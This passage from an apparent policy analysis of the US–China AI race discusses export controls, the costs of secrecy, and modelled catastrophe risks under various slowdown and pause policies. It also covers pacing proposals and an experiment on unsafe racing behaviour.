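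The threats may already have had some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. The developers may have wanted to stop collecting, or only to learn how much they could safely do.

The record of earlier penalties is less encouraging. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 but has still built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Just Security reports that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to avoid restrictions. A rule extending the list to companies at least half-owned by listed ones would have countered this, but Washington had suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons that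 the United States can't yet refine in large enough quantities.

If the measures of late 2026 add several months to the measured lag and the increase lasts, then closing leaks is a real alternative to both racing and slowing down. If the lag grows only until Chinese companies find new suppliers and accounts, then the leaks are too hard to close. In either case, export controls and sanctions don't help someone who is worried about another American company.

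### What secrecy costs the leader

A leader that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue and keeps the model from people who could use it for defence. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April. One of them, the team behind the Firefox web browser, fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. The partners got that benefit without a public release, but organisations outside the programme had to wait.

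Restriction also works only for a while. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. It estimates that AI models' hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, so defenders would have to repeat their work with each new generation of models.

Protecting the weights from the most capable states also costs money. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small data centre built to stop such attackers, and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. The leading companies spend far more than that on chips, so strict security probably hurts them more by slowing their research than by adding to their expenses.

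Secrecy about research makes it harder for outsiders to judge the risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish more about how AI progress works in general and how far they have automated their own research. They argue that the leading companies in both countries already understand most of the general science, so publishing it wouldn't change who is ahead. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet know about. If they are right, the leader could publish a good deal without helping its rivals much.

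People who fear AI companies have another reason to dislike secrecy. IFP warns that a company gains power over everyone else as its private models pull further ahead of its public ones. A policy that keeps a foreign rival further behind can therefore make a domestic company more dangerous.

### What happens if the leader slows down

If most of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower slows down too. In the worked example, a leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, though with a shorter lead. If most of the follower's progress comes from its own research, the lead soon disappears. Gan's longer model compares several followers that all start six months behind:

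| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. If the leader slowed down even slightly and stayed slower, the follower would eventually overtake it. The 4.4 months is for a follower that copies nothing, so one that also copied would be faster still. Chinese developers are far from having equal compute, with perhaps a tenth of the leader's. Two large American companies may be close to equal, and neither can slow down alone for long without losing its place.

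The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan estimates the chance of a catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI) as the leader goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this estimate, the follower races throughout and learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

| What the leader does | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both countries go on to finish |
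|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Races, but moves compute from customers to safety | 57% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down throughout and does more safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

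The last two policies slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. Each lowers the risk from the leader's models, but both countries then spend longer at high capability. The follower also nearly catches up while knowing less about how to keep its models safe. In the first column, the follower causes 13 percentage points of the risk in a full-speed race and 47 under the risk ceiling.

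Gan sets the chance of catastrophe for a leader racing alone at 75%, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project example, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The warning about late slowdowns also depends on the first column's assumption that whoever finishes first makes the other country safe too, perhaps by stopping its programme. In the second column, neither late slowdown is worse than racing, though neither helps much. The comparison between the two 12-month pauses is more useful because it shows that most of a pause's benefit comes from the safety research done during it.

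### Positions on pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

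Amodei's call is compatible with his company's wish for a long lead over China. In May, Anthropic argued for lengthening the lead by closing leaks, and said that safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength. Together, these positions amount to slowing China first, then using some of the lead to go more slowly. Whether that works depends on how long China would take to catch up, which nobody has measured.

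IFP proposes a narrower kind of pacing. The government would define which automated research is too dangerous, and would encourage a company to move chips and staff to other work only if the company crossed that line. AI might still improve much faster under this proposal than it does today. IFP would let the other work be either safety research or serving customers, but in Gan's scenario a pause reduces the risk far more if the compute goes to safety.

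An agreement for both countries to pause would remove the danger that the follower carries on while the leader stops, but it would weaken over time. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer a country waited before secretly resuming research, the faster it could go. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it first honours the pause for a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, even though the capability gap is the same. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

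### How racing changes the rival's behaviour

So far we have assumed that the follower keeps to its own plans whatever the leader does. A real rival may respond to racing by working faster or taking more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this on people recruited online.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments for individual rounds, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. For someone who always chose unsafe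 development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants made unsafe choices about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people copied their rival's risk-taking. Among participants who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. This effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance in a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

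The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to make another. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and they couldn't copy each other's technology. The experiment gives some reason to expect a rival to match a leader's risks, but it doesn't show that a larger lead makes the rival more reckless.

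A rival that speeds up in response to the leader's racing would also reduce the leader's gain. Suppose the leader in the worked example doubles its speed and the follower responds by speeding up its own research by 50%. The catch-up time eventually reaches about 14 months instead of 17, so the response removes more than half of the gain. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, the follower would need 2.25 times as much research compute to speed up this much, which is another reason chip controls matter.

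Gan's model includes copying but not this kind of response, because the follower's effort is fixed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that respond to each other but can't copy. When an advance brings little risk of disaster, both companies race. When the risk is high, fear of a disaster that would end both companies' profits can keep them to a safe pace without government intervention. When the risk is moderate, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

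Adding copying to that model shows why a company might race for profit even if its lead never grew. In that model, a company's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount as its rival's capability rises. Suppose one more unit of capability raises the company's profit by 3% and one more unit for its rival lowers it by 2%. If the rival copies the whole advance, the company gains no lead but still earns about 1% more, so it has a reason to continue. A government that races only to stay ahead would not.
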